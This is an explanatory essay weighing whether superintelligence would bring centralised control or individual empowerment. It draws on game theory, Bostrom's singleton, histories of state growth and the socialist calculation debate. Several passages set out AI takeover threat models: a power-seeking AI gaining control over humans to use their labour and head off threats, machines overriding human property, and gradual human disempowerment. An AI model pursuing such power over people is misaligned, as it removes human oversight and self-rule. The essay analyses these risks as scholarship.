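# Would superintelligence bring centralised control or greater individual freedom?

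## What exactly is being asked?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in practically every cognitive task. If people ever build it, it would make it much easier to coordinate many agents' actions, whether by command, agreement or prices. Some writers expect this to strengthen rule from the top, while others expect it to give individuals more power over their own lives. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) lays out this disagreement in the fourth chapter of *Life 3.0*, where he asks what superintelligence would do to existing human hierarchies. He expects technology to keep extending coordination over ever larger distances, as it has so far, but writes that "we clearly don't know the answer yet" on whether the result will be a more authoritarian world or greater individual empowerment.

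Centralised control and individual empowerment are not quite opposites, although the question presents them that way. Centralised control means that one person, group or institution makes most decisions that affect others, or can override them. Individual empowerment means that ordinary people can do, refuse and influence more without permission from above. A society could have both, or neither. Who is in charge matters most if AI systems do what some person or group wants. Systems that pursue goals of their own would be a separate problem.

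Nobody has yet shown that superintelligence exists. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, declared it close in November 2026 and attributed the remaining gaps to specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* covered the same remarks but called superintelligence hypothetical, with no agreed threshold. It noted that current systems solve advanced mathematics but still make basic errors in multi-step projects. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than forecasts of imminent superintelligence project.

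### How a hierarchy holds together

A hierarchy is an arrangement in which higher levels can direct or punish lower ones. Tegmark explains why hierarchies last with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium: a combination of strategies in which no party can do better by changing its own strategy while all the others keep theirs. In symbols, let sᵢ be what party i does, s₋ᵢ what everyone else does, and uᵢ the payoff to i. The combination is an equilibrium if uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every party i and every alternative t. (Tegmark's own wording is slightly stricter: any party that switched would end up worse off, which rules out ties.)

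Cooperation in a large group often fails this test, because each member gains by cheating while the rest do their share. He answers that everyone may benefit from giving up some power to a higher level that punishes cheats. For example, citizens let a government enforce laws, and the cells of a body are subject to an immune system that kills those that turn cancerous or release viruses.

In an invented example, ten households share an irrigation ditch. A day's work on it takes a household effort worth 10 coins and adds 30 coins to the valley's harvest, 3 for each household. If everyone works, each household comes out 20 coins ahead. But a household that stays at home saves 10 coins and loses only 3, so it gains 7 by shirking, whatever its neighbours do. Every household therefore shirks, the ditch silts up, and nobody gains anything. The households then appoint a warden, who fines each shirker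 8 coins and charges every household 5 for the service. The fine is more than the 7 coins gained by shirking, so everyone works and each household comes out 15 coins ahead.

Tegmark adds that the hierarchy is stable only if the equilibrium also holds between levels, because citizens may overthrow a government that gives them too little in return for obedience. But the Nash condition concerns one party switching alone, and overthrowing a government takes many people. Suppose the warden raises the charge to 25 and fines anyone who withholds it 30. Every household is now 5 coins worse off than with no warden and no ditch, yet a household that refuses by itself pays 30 to save 25. The extortion is therefore a Nash equilibrium. It ends only if enough households refuse together, which requires them to find each other, talk, and believe that the others will also refuse.

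The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, rejects game-theoretic analysis entirely in a commentary that touches on spying. It argues that the individual and the state are too unequal in power for anything resembling a game to exist between them, and that in a democracy the people collectively decide how much power the state has. The objection goes too far, since game theory can be applied to unequal players. But the ACLU is right to stress collective action. AI's effect on citizens' ability to act together could matter as much as its effect on each of them individually.

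Leaving is a different kind of check because one household can do it alone. Tegmark contrasts most companies, whose employees are free to leave, with religious cults, which strongly discourage leaving, and North Korea, whose citizens can't leave. If a household could move to the next valley and end up with 12 coins there, the warden could charge at most 8 before people started leaving.

New technology changes these calculations. Tegmark writes that surveillance can give higher levels more power over their subordinates, while cryptography (the mathematics of keeping information secret) and online access to a free press and education can empower individuals. In the valley, a warden who catches only half the shirkers has to set the fine above 14 to deter them, but one who sees everything can deter them with a fine just above 7. This surveillance would also reveal the households' plan to refuse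 together, though encrypted messages would help them hide it.

The contrast between the two technologies isn't clear-cut. In *Tour Of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, Garfinkel considers predictions that cryptography will make "privacy-preserving" surveillance possible. By computing on confidential data, an agency might, for example, search records for a match without reading the rest. Citizens would keep more of their privacy, but the agency would still become more powerful. A given cipher also doesn't protect people for ever. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December 2026, the US government and eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers.

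Many different hierarchies can pass the equilibrium test. They can rest mainly on fear or mainly on benefits, and they can let the lower levels vote or only persuade or pass information upwards. Tegmark regards today's world of competing nations and multinational corporations as one equilibrium. He thinks a single world federation, with police but no armies, would probably be another, even with 2017 technology, although the present population might be unable or unwilling to switch to it. So the theory helps to identify arrangements that could last once they were in place, but it can't by itself predict which of them superintelligence would lead to.

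### One centre or several

A unipolar world has one dominant centre of power, while a multipolar world has several that check one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a more exact term, "singleton", for the extreme case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

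Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom even counts a universal, self-enforcing moral code, provided that it produced coordinated action at the level of world society. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Singletons share the ability to solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. But Bostrom worries that there would be no independent societies outside a singleton. Today, a badly run country may lose ground to competitors or face intervention. Some of its people emigrate, foreign science reaches it, and more successful neighbours give reformers a model. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety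 of societies within itself as insurance.

He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, but calls the matter open. Tegmark doesn't commit himself either, but he asks why a balance among several superintelligences should stay stable for millennia when they might merge or the smartest might take over. The economist Robin Hanson objects in his review, *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, that related systems haven't usually collapsed into one so far, and that a slow trend towards coordination hardly implies that a single AI will quickly take over the world. This is a good objection to a sudden takeover, but it has less force against a singleton that forms gradually, by treaty or merger.

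### Power to and power over

Whether a single centre leaves people free depends on the kind of power it holds. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses political philosophy's distinction between "power over" and "power to". A person has power over others to the extent that he or she can get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, including those that make up a flourishing life.

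Power over people need not harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. He calls illegitimate power over someone "domination", which always disempowers somebody. But people can gain "power to", the ability to do things, without disempowering anyone. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and be able to do more as a result, and the patients can do more as well.

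AI could therefore increase everyone's power to do things while shifting power over others towards a few. Forecasts that AI will empower people and that it will concentrate power can both come true. Each kind of power can also be used to gain the other. Bales argues that control over humans would let a power-seeking AI system use their labour and stop them from threatening what it had already gained. Human rulers and owners have the same two motives for seeking control. A government or company whose capacities grew much faster than everyone else's might use that advantage to control them, even if nobody had become poorer.

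A person can also be in control of some things and not others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Someone might choose her job, friends and religion but have no say in the laws she lives under.

The word "empowerment" can hide these differences. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says AI should "maximize human empowerment" and so calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Whoever enforced those limits would have power over AI developers in order to protect everyone else's power to shape the future.

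### Four combinations

Bostrom's democratic world republic would combine a strong centre with free individuals. No rival could challenge it, but its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals, and Bostrom says it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends. Individual freedom would depend on whether voters keep control of the centre once it has no rivals.

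In a scenario that Tegmark calls the benevolent dictator, which looks similar at first, a superintelligent AI has ended poverty and disease. People choose among sectors devoted to learning, art, religion or pleasure, and can move between them. They also wear bracelets that can monitor, sedate or execute them, and those who want more say in how society runs keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. They have vast power to enjoy life, but they can't influence or refuse the universal rules, so they are not free by the definition of empowerment given above.

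Tegmark describes a world with a strong centre and unfree individuals in the scenario he names after George Orwell's *1984*. A surveillance state run by humans bans certain kinds of AI research, which permanently halts progress towards superintelligence. Such a state could become totalitarian, meaning that it seeks to control private as well as public life and tolerates no independent organisations. A merely authoritarian government may leave families, churches and firms alone as long as they stay out of politics. The scenario shows that a world can end up under permanent central control without ever building a superintelligence.

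The same book describes a world without central control, where individuals are free, which it calls a libertarian utopia. Many superintelligent AIs compete and cooperate, the only rule is the protection of private property, and humans own land from which they may exclude machines. Tegmark doubts that it would last, because the machines would need nothing from humans and would have little reason to keep respecting their property. The machines might also persuade people to sell. Even while it lasted, some people could keep all their rights but live in squalor or indentured servitude, with very little power to do anything.

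People can also lose their influence with nobody in charge. Chin and colleagues summarise an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which AI disrupts society in small steps and the economy, culture and states each drift away from human preferences because of the incentives at work in them. Competition could drive this drift if firms that insist on human managers lose business to firms that don't, and their competitors replace their own managers in response, until people make hardly any important decisions. In the end humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Bales calls the loss of humanity's say over the shape of civilisation disenfranchisement, but he is writing about AI systems that seize power, and he considers the case for the most radical outcomes speculative. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require AI systems to seize power,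 or perhaps even to disobey, since each could be doing what its owner asked. It is still an argument about incentives, and no whole society has been observed going this way. If this did happen, breaking up concentrated power would help little, because no dictator or monopoly would hold the influence people had lost.

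## Has the growth of large-scale coordination brought more control or more freedom?

States have grown much larger over the past 5,000 years, but freedom hasn't risen or fallen steadily with them. Many foraging peoples lived without rulers, many early states were despotic, and some of today's largest countries hold competitive elections. This history gives some reason to expect that superintelligence would extend coordination further, but it is much weaker evidence about who would be in charge.

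Tegmark bases that expectation on two effects of technology. Better transport makes coordination more valuable, because distant parties can gain from exchanging goods and people, and better communication makes coordination easier. In his account, these improvements have repeatedly added a new level of organisation. Cells that could signal to their neighbours formed small multicellular organisms, and circulatory and nervous systems made large animals possible. Language let humans form villages, and later inventions led to the empires of antiquity. He regards globalisation as the latest step in a trend several billion years old. He thinks the members of these larger systems have usually kept much of their autonomy, though he mentions commentators who believe life in a hierarchy has sometimes made the members more alike and easier to replace.

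### What the parts gave up

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the biological half of this story stricter with their theory of "major evolutionary transitions". Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter on the history of intelligence, summarises the theory. In a major transition, entities that could replicate on their own join together and can then replicate only as a whole. They also divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. The 1995 list of eight transitions starts with molecules gathering in compartments, includes complex cells, multicellular bodies and insect colonies with sterile castes, and ends with the step from primate to human societies through language.

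In exchange, the parts lose their independence. A liver cell can't leave the body and start its own lineage, and if it starts multiplying on its own, the result is cancer. Tegmark groups the cells of a human body with the citizens of North Korea, as members of a hierarchy they can't leave.

But obedience can require a greater sacrifice from a citizen than from a cell. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies without descendants loses little in evolutionary terms, since its genes pass on through the eggs or sperm. Citizens aren't copies of one another, so a person whom the state sacrifices doesn't pass on their genes in this way. People also still have children of their own, so human societies don't meet the first condition for a major transition in the way that bodies do. The biology therefore supports the idea that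 new levels of organisation keep forming, but it is weak evidence that individuals will end up like cells.

Antikythera argues that city dwellers have nevertheless become almost as dependent as cells in a body. It contrasts them with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with no social hierarchy and little specialisation. A Pirahã adult can walk into the jungle naked and come out three days later with baskets of food, which hardly any New Yorker could do. This self-reliance has a harsh side. The linguist Daniel Everett, who lived with the Pirahã, described a woman who screamed through a day of obstructed labour within earshot of others. Nobody came, and she and the baby died.

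So New Yorkers can do far more than the Pirahã with other people's help, but far less without it. This dependence matters for power because it makes leaving harder. In the irrigation valley described earlier, each household earned 20 coins before the warden's charge and could get 12 by moving away, so the warden could charge at most 8. If households forgot how to farm without the ditch and could earn only 5 elsewhere, the warden could charge up to 15 without any new laws or weapons.

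### The optimistic reading

The journalist Robert Wright takes a much more optimistic view of the same history in *Nonzero* (2000). His title refers to non-zero-sum games, in which players can gain or lose together. Wright argues that evolution and human history have both kept creating new games of this kind. Writing, money and better transport let strangers trade and cooperate, and societies that took these opportunities outgrew those that didn't. In his account, war also gives people a strong reason to work together against an outside enemy.

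Wright is also hopeful about freedom. He argues that rulers who keep their subjects from trading ideas and information lose wealth, and eventually lose power relative to freer rivals. They therefore have to choose, at least in part, between tight control and prosperity.

This reading is weak because a game can be non-zero-sum and still give almost everything to one player. If nobody can leave the valley and the warden charges each household 19 coins, everybody still gains from cooperation, but each household is only 1 coin better off than with no ditch, while the warden collects 190. Wright's argument about freedom also needs the premise that prosperity depends on large numbers of people who think and trade for themselves. That has been true of rich economies so far.

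### How fast have states grown?

In a 1978 essay, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about three thousand years ago the world had several hundred thousand independent political units of every size, from villages upwards. He extrapolated the decline in their number and projected a single world state in about 2300.

The political scientist Rein Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) gives more weight to large states by using an "effective number" of political entities. The usual formula for such a number is N = 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is each state's share of the world's land or people. Four equal states give N = 4, but if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, N is about 1.9. Taagepera found that the effective number by area fell over 5,000 years from close to a million to 24. The number by population fell from about a thousand to 15. He extrapolated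 these trends to a single world polity in about the year 4000.

In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) tracked the largest state's share of the world's land and population. Their extrapolation reaches 100% around the year 4400 for land and 5300 for population, with a combined date of about 5000. They warn that "projections are not predictions", but consider a single world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

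The projected date of a world state depends heavily on the measure used. The end points of the 1997 figures alone imply that the effective number halved about every 330 years by area and every 825 years by population. If those rates continued, a world state would emerge around the year 3500 by area or 5200 by population. None of these curves gives a reason to expect the last two dozen powers to merge as readily as the first million villages did.

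Growth has also been uneven. In a 1997 article, Taagepera identifies three sudden increases in the size of states, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and reports that large polities stayed above half their peak size for a median of 130 years. Taagepera and Nemčok connect the phases of growth with changes in the speed of messages, which fits Tegmark's explanation. Electronic messages already travel at close to the speed of light, so AI can't bring another such increase in speed on Earth, but it could improve how a central authority uses the messages it receives.

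Recent history doesn't support a simple link between better communication and larger states. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonial empires broke up. Satellites and the internet spread during the same period. Coordination probably kept growing too, through trade, treaties and bodies such as the European Union. If so, coordination can grow while the number of independent governments rises.

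### Complexity as a single number

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) compares past societies on nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, professional government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts, and money. The team derived these from 51 variables in Seshat, a databank in which researchers and historians code facts about past societies. They chose three places in each of ten world regions: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. For each place, they recorded which polity (independent political unit) held it at the turn of every century, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900.

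They then tested whether one number could summarise all nine characteristics. They used principal component analysis, which puts the characteristics x₁ to x₉ on a common scale and finds the weights w₁ to w₉, with Σwⱼ² = 1, that make the weighted sum Σwⱼxⱼ vary as much as possible between societies. The best sum captured 77.2% of the total variation, compared with about a ninth if the characteristics were unrelated and all of it if they always rose and fell in step.

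A second test predicted each region using data from the rest of the world. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. North America had a median score of 0.91, although its societies had developed apart from those of Eurasia. Southeast Asia had a median of only 0.08, with just eight cases to predict. About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries were missing, so the team repeated the analysis with many different sets of plausible values.

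The number's main limitation for the question of freedom is that none of the nine characteristics measures whether people could leave, speak freely or remove a ruler. A society scores higher for having judges, whether they protect the weak or serve the king. Turchin and colleagues stress that more complex societies are not necessarily "better", and they were still collecting data on the balance between autocratic and shared power.

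Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, reanalysed the same data to find out how societies became more complex. They point out that the 414 "societies" are 414 observations of 285 polities, because a polity that lasted for centuries appears several times. They also show that a single number can hide a pattern, since a straight line through points that lie exactly on a long wavy line captures 98% of the variation but misses the wave.

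In the Seshat data, too, growth comes in phases. Societies at first grow mainly in population and territory. Once they pass what Shin and colleagues call the scale threshold, writing, texts and money develop faster than size. Beyond an information threshold, size again grows faster. This is plausibly because a state can only get so big before it needs better records.

Better records also help rulers control individuals directly. The Kansai region of Japan was just below the information threshold in about AD 400 and had passed it by 500. The archaeologist Koji Mizoguchi, whom Shin and colleagues cite, describes its elite at that point as preparing for the "registration and direct control of commoners". By 600 the region had a palace, a national treasury and a formal law code, and the dominant clan controlled a considerably larger area.

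Societies past the information threshold also look more alike. Shin and colleagues suggest that competition may have eliminated the unusual ones, though they caution that Seshat's variables, chosen with pre-modern societies in mind, may have reached their maximum. If the convergence is real, it weakens one of the protections Bostrom valued in a world of many states, because people have fewer kinds of society to learn from or move to.

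These results are less independent than the number of papers suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat data. Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the data. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, found that 271 past societies fall into two clearly separate groups. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters, but attribute them largely to differences in how developed societies already were when their Seshat records begin.

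### Growth through war

Tegmark's and Wright's explanations both suggest that larger units form because their members benefit. War is another, much less reassuring explanation. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of theory by testing 17 possible causes of growing complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported model combined rising farm productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

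The finding depends on how the team measured war. Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*, a visual presentation of the data, explains that the team used the sophistication and variety of a society's weapons as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. This is reasonable, but weapons also reflect wealth and contact with inventive neighbours. Big Think reported that not everyone was convinced.

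Work on the growth of empires also points to conquest. *Comparing World-Systems* examines 21 occasions when the largest empires became much larger than any before them. It tentatively attributes 13 of these to "marcher states", young states that conquered the core of an older civilisation from its edge.

Competition can change how people live even when almost nobody wants the change. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as an example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Yet early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than the foragers they displaced. Foragers could not have acted together to prevent this, because global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology. Kulveit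 and colleagues fear a similar drift from AI.

If war and competition drove much of the growth in large-scale coordination, large states could have spread by beating small ones, without making their own members freer or better off.

### What happened to freedom?

Accounts of this history usually start with the equality of mobile foragers. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that this equality took constant effort. Some people always wanted to dominate, and the rest joined together to stop them, first with ridicule and disobedience, and sometimes by expelling or killing a persistent bully. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the group dominates anyone who tries to rule it. The households in the valley found this kind of joint refusal so difficult, but it is easier in a band of a few dozen people who talk every day, all own hunting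 weapons and can walk away.

How far back this equality goes is uncertain. According to Antikythera, close-knit egalitarian communities were very likely the norm through most of prehistory, but modern foragers are an imperfect guide to prehistoric ones. Many live on land that farmers didn't want. Foragers who settled beside rich fishing grounds on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles and slaves. Where equality did exist, it often applied more fully to adult men than to women.

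In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that many early states lived on cereals because they were easy to tax. Wheat, barley and rice ripen above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see the crop, measure it and carry it away. Farmers can leave roots such as cassava in the soil until he has gone. Scott also argued that early states relied heavily on captives and forced labour and kept losing subjects who ran away, and that some city walls may have served partly to keep people in. He suspected that many people lived better after a state collapsed.

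Peter Turchin, who led the Seshat studies, described the whole history as a zigzag in *Ultrasociety* (2016). Humans' ape ancestors had dominant males, foragers suppressed them, and the god-kings of the first large states brought domination back in a more extreme form. Later states again limited their rulers. Turchin thinks war helped cause the last two turns. It first made war leaders into kings, then destroyed states so unequal that their subjects had little reason to fight for them. He thinks rulers were also limited by religions and philosophies of the first millennium BC, which held that even kings must obey a moral law.

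The last turn is the hopeful part of the story, but Turchin and colleagues presented it in 2018 as a hypothesis they still had to test. If the hypothesis is right, the turn depended on rulers' need for willing soldiers.

### Why some rulers had to ask

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage studies "early democracy", in which a ruler had to govern with a council or assembly. It arose independently in many places, including among the Huron of North America and in Tlaxcala in central Mexico. Stasavage found it more often where rulers couldn't easily tell how much their subjects produced and had no bureaucracy to find out.

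Suppose a village harvests 60 sacks of grain in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and needs 30 to live on. A ruler who can't tell the years apart can safely ask for only 10 sacks, because a demand for 30 would leave the villagers without enough to live on in a bad year. The villagers, who know what they harvested, might agree to pay 20 in good years if their own council decides what the tax is for, which gives the ruler a reason to share power. A ruler with clerks who measure every field no longer has that reason, because the ruler can take 30 in good years without consulting anybody.

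Ali Ahmed and Stasavage tested the idea in *Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), using a standard anthropological sample of 186 societies. Councils were more common where the land's suitability for farming varied a lot over short distances, which makes harvests harder to estimate. Bureaucracy seemed to substitute for councils. These are correlations, and other explanations are possible. For example, rugged land may be harder to conquer as well as to tax, so its people could bargain from a stronger position even with a well-informed ruler.

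Stasavage's account also helps explain why China and western Europe diverged. Chinese dynasties built a capable bureaucracy early and had little need for assemblies. Medieval European kings had weak administrations and had to call assemblies to get taxes. When European states later became much stronger, some of these assemblies were already well established and survived. Bureaucracy and democracy can therefore coexist, but the order in which they develop seems to matter.

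Modern democracy gives far more people a share of power than early democracy did, but each share is smaller. The old councils often represented only a small part of the population, but their members took part regularly and could withhold what the ruler needed. Today nearly all adults can vote, usually once every few years, and most have little influence in between.

Of all the historical findings, this is the one that bears most directly on AI, because AI makes measurement cheap. A ruler with machines that could estimate everyone's output would have the advantages of the clerks without having to pay or trust them. (The argument is related to Friedrich Hayek's claim, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) summarise in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, that central planning is not feasible because the necessary knowledge is dispersed throughout the economy.)

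### How far does the trend carry over?

Scale and freedom are separate variables. India and China each have about 1.4 billion people, but only India chooses its national government in competitive elections. Using the Seshat data, Shin and colleagues found that Upper Egypt in about 3600 BC and the Icelandic Commonwealth of about AD 1000 had similar complexity scores. Within several centuries Egypt was a kingdom under the pharaohs, while Iceland had no king and settled its laws and disputes in assemblies.

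The surviving records are biased towards states. Turchin and colleagues found small early societies the hardest to code, and their method excludes any polity too short-lived to span the turn of a century. Scott complained more broadly that in archaeology, people who build in stone and keep tax lists leave far more behind than people who avoid doing either. People who fled states or never joined one may have been numerous for most of history. This bias probably makes the growth of states look more inevitable than it was, and it hides much of the freedom that existed outside them.

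The 30 places in the Seshat sample also aren't independent cases, because neighbours copied and conquered each other. The Americas before 1492 come closest to an independent case, and history went differently there. Few of the American societies in the sample passed the scale threshold, and Shin and colleagues think the main reason may be that the continents had almost no animals able to carry people or heavy loads. The clearest exception was the Inca realm around Cuzco, where llamas could carry goods but not warriors. The sample omits the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, so it may overstate the contrast with the rest of the world. Even so, the trend isn't much like a law of nature if it could depend on the local supply of pack animals.

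Assadi raises a different problem with extrapolation. For most of history, nobody had the technology to run a world government that could solve global coordination problems. That past societies failed to choose their own direction is therefore limited evidence about later societies that have this technology. Such a government could be good or bad for freedom, because if it were strong enough to stop unwanted competition, it could also stop many other things.

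The speed of light limits control from a distance. Tegmark notes that a message to the Andromeda galaxy and back would take more than five million years, so a ruler there couldn't manage anyone's daily life here. He applies the same reasoning to Earth, where a signal needs about 0.1 seconds for the round trip across the planet. A small AI that performs one operation every billionth of a second would complete 100 million in that time. If each operation is equivalent to a human thought lasting a tenth of a second, the wait would feel like 10 million seconds, or about four months. It would therefore be very inefficient for a planet-wide AI to approve every step the small AI took.

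The speed of light does little to protect people on Earth from centralised control, though it does much more for distant colonies and fast machines. People think on roughly the timescale of the delay, so they could receive instructions from the other side of the world with no noticeable wait. A ruler also doesn't need to approve every action, only to be able to intervene where it matters. Tegmark remarks that even Stalin didn't regulate when his citizens went to the bathroom, and Stalin's power over them was immense.

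Any growth in coordination that superintelligence might bring would differ from past growth mainly in who does the work. Every empire so far has relied on people at every level. Its clerks could take bribes or lose files, its peasants could hide grain or run away, and its soldiers could refuse to fire. Rulers had to pay, persuade or frighten many people at once, and many of the freedoms people won came from that need. If machines did these jobs, coordination could keep growing without rulers needing so many people's cooperation.

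## Could one centre run a society if machines could process the knowledge?

A ruler with obedient machines would still have to know what orders to give them. Since the 1920s, one of the main arguments against central control has been that no single authority could know enough to run a whole economy well. Part of this argument is that the task requires too much calculation, and superintelligence would largely remove that objection. Economists disagree about the other part, which is that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. A centre that did know enough could still use its knowledge for its own benefit.

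### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns every mine, machine and factory but lets people swap the consumer goods it hands out. A beer drinker can trade his soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer, so beer and soft drinks have prices of a sort. But nobody buys or sells machines or iron ore, so these have no prices.

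Without such prices, Mises argued, the state can't choose sensibly between methods of production. Suppose it needs energy and could either build a power station on a river or extend a coal mine. Each project uses a different mixture of steel, labour and time, and the planners need a common unit to tell which mixture costs more. In a market, money provides that unit, because the price of steel reflects what other people would pay to use it for something else. Mises accepted that a father could run a small household economy without prices, since he could oversee all the work himself, but thought a modern economy was far too complicated for any single mind to run that way.

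The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that the state could find the missing prices by trial and error. Jacek Kochanowicz summarises the scheme in his introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises. A Central Planning Board announces a price for every input. The heads of state-owned enterprises treat these prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. If factories order 140 tonnes of steel at the announced price and the mills offer only 100, the Board raises the price until the two match, without needing to know what the steel is for. Abba Lerner defended a similar form of market socialism. Lange credited Mises with making socialists take the problem seriously, and proposed that the planners put up a statue of him.

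Lange's scheme gives the planners prices, but it also needs managers who follow the rules. Friedrich Hayek, who became the best-known critic of planning, objected in 1940 that the heads of enterprises had no clear reason to do so, and that checking their sums would take an army of controllers. The Soviet Union, which planned by command rather than by Lange's method, shows how badly such motives can go wrong. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist who wrote the foreword to the same edition, recalls that planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so an enterprise that spent more earned more. (The Ludwig von Mises Institute published the edition, and neither commentator is neutral.)

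When computers arrived, some planners hoped that their speed would solve the problem. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at a cost equivalent to more than a trillion dollars today. Lange came to describe the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". But Maltsev remembers the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that even computers would need 30,000 years to work out a complete and balanced plan for a single year. An objection based only on the amount of arithmetic won't hold for long if computers double in speed every two years, because a calculation that takes 30,000 years today will then take about one year three decades from now.

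### What would the centre have to know?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the main difficulty in planning an economy is knowledge rather than calculation. If one mind knew everybody's wants and all the available resources, finding the best use for them would be a matter of logic. In the best arrangement, any two materials would trade off at the same rate in all their uses. Suppose one workshop could give up 3 kg of copper for 1 kg of tin and still make just as much, while another could swap them one for one. If the first gives the second 2 kg of copper for 1 kg of tin, both can make more. A planner who knew both rates could order the swap, but in practice each workshop knows its own rate and perhaps nobody knows both.

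Hayek was thinking of knowledge about particular times and places. For example, a shipper makes a living by using steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is standing idle. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change. It also gets lost in statistics, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in quality or location, and those differences may determine what someone should do with the goods. He concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

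Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it but can't easily write it down or pass it on. Hayek doesn't use the word in his essay; the idea comes mostly from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses from a borrower's posture and rhythm of speech that something is wrong, but couldn't list the cues. Polanyi argued that no amount of theory about cars could replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars now exist because a machine can learn from examples without anybody stating the rules. Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while the bank manager has to interpret another person. Interpreting people may well be a barrier for today's systems, but it is hard to see why it would stop a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

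Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge they don't have themselves. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine.

Later economists made this claim exact. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) credits Mount and Reiter (1974) with proving that no mechanism can reach efficient outcomes with less information than competitive markets use, and Jordan (1982) with proving that no other mechanism can do it with as little. Information here means how many separate numbers the participants have to communicate. With N people and L goods, competitive trade needs N(L − 1), so ten households trading three goods need 20. The proofs cover simple economies in which, for example, one person's production doesn't pollute another's land, and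 they show only that markets economise on communication. A centre with sensors everywhere and very low communication costs could tolerate using more information than a market needs.

A superintelligent planner might still use prices. Hayek pointed out that even a single mind with all the data would give each scarce resource an index of its value, to avoid reworking the whole plan after every small change. But these internal prices would only save the planner work, without giving anyone else the right to refuse an offer or start a rival business.

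### How complex a task can a hierarchy handle?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby found a related limit in control theory, which applies to thermostats as well as governments. He called it the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. There are then at least D/R different outcomes, so to keep a system in one desired state, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

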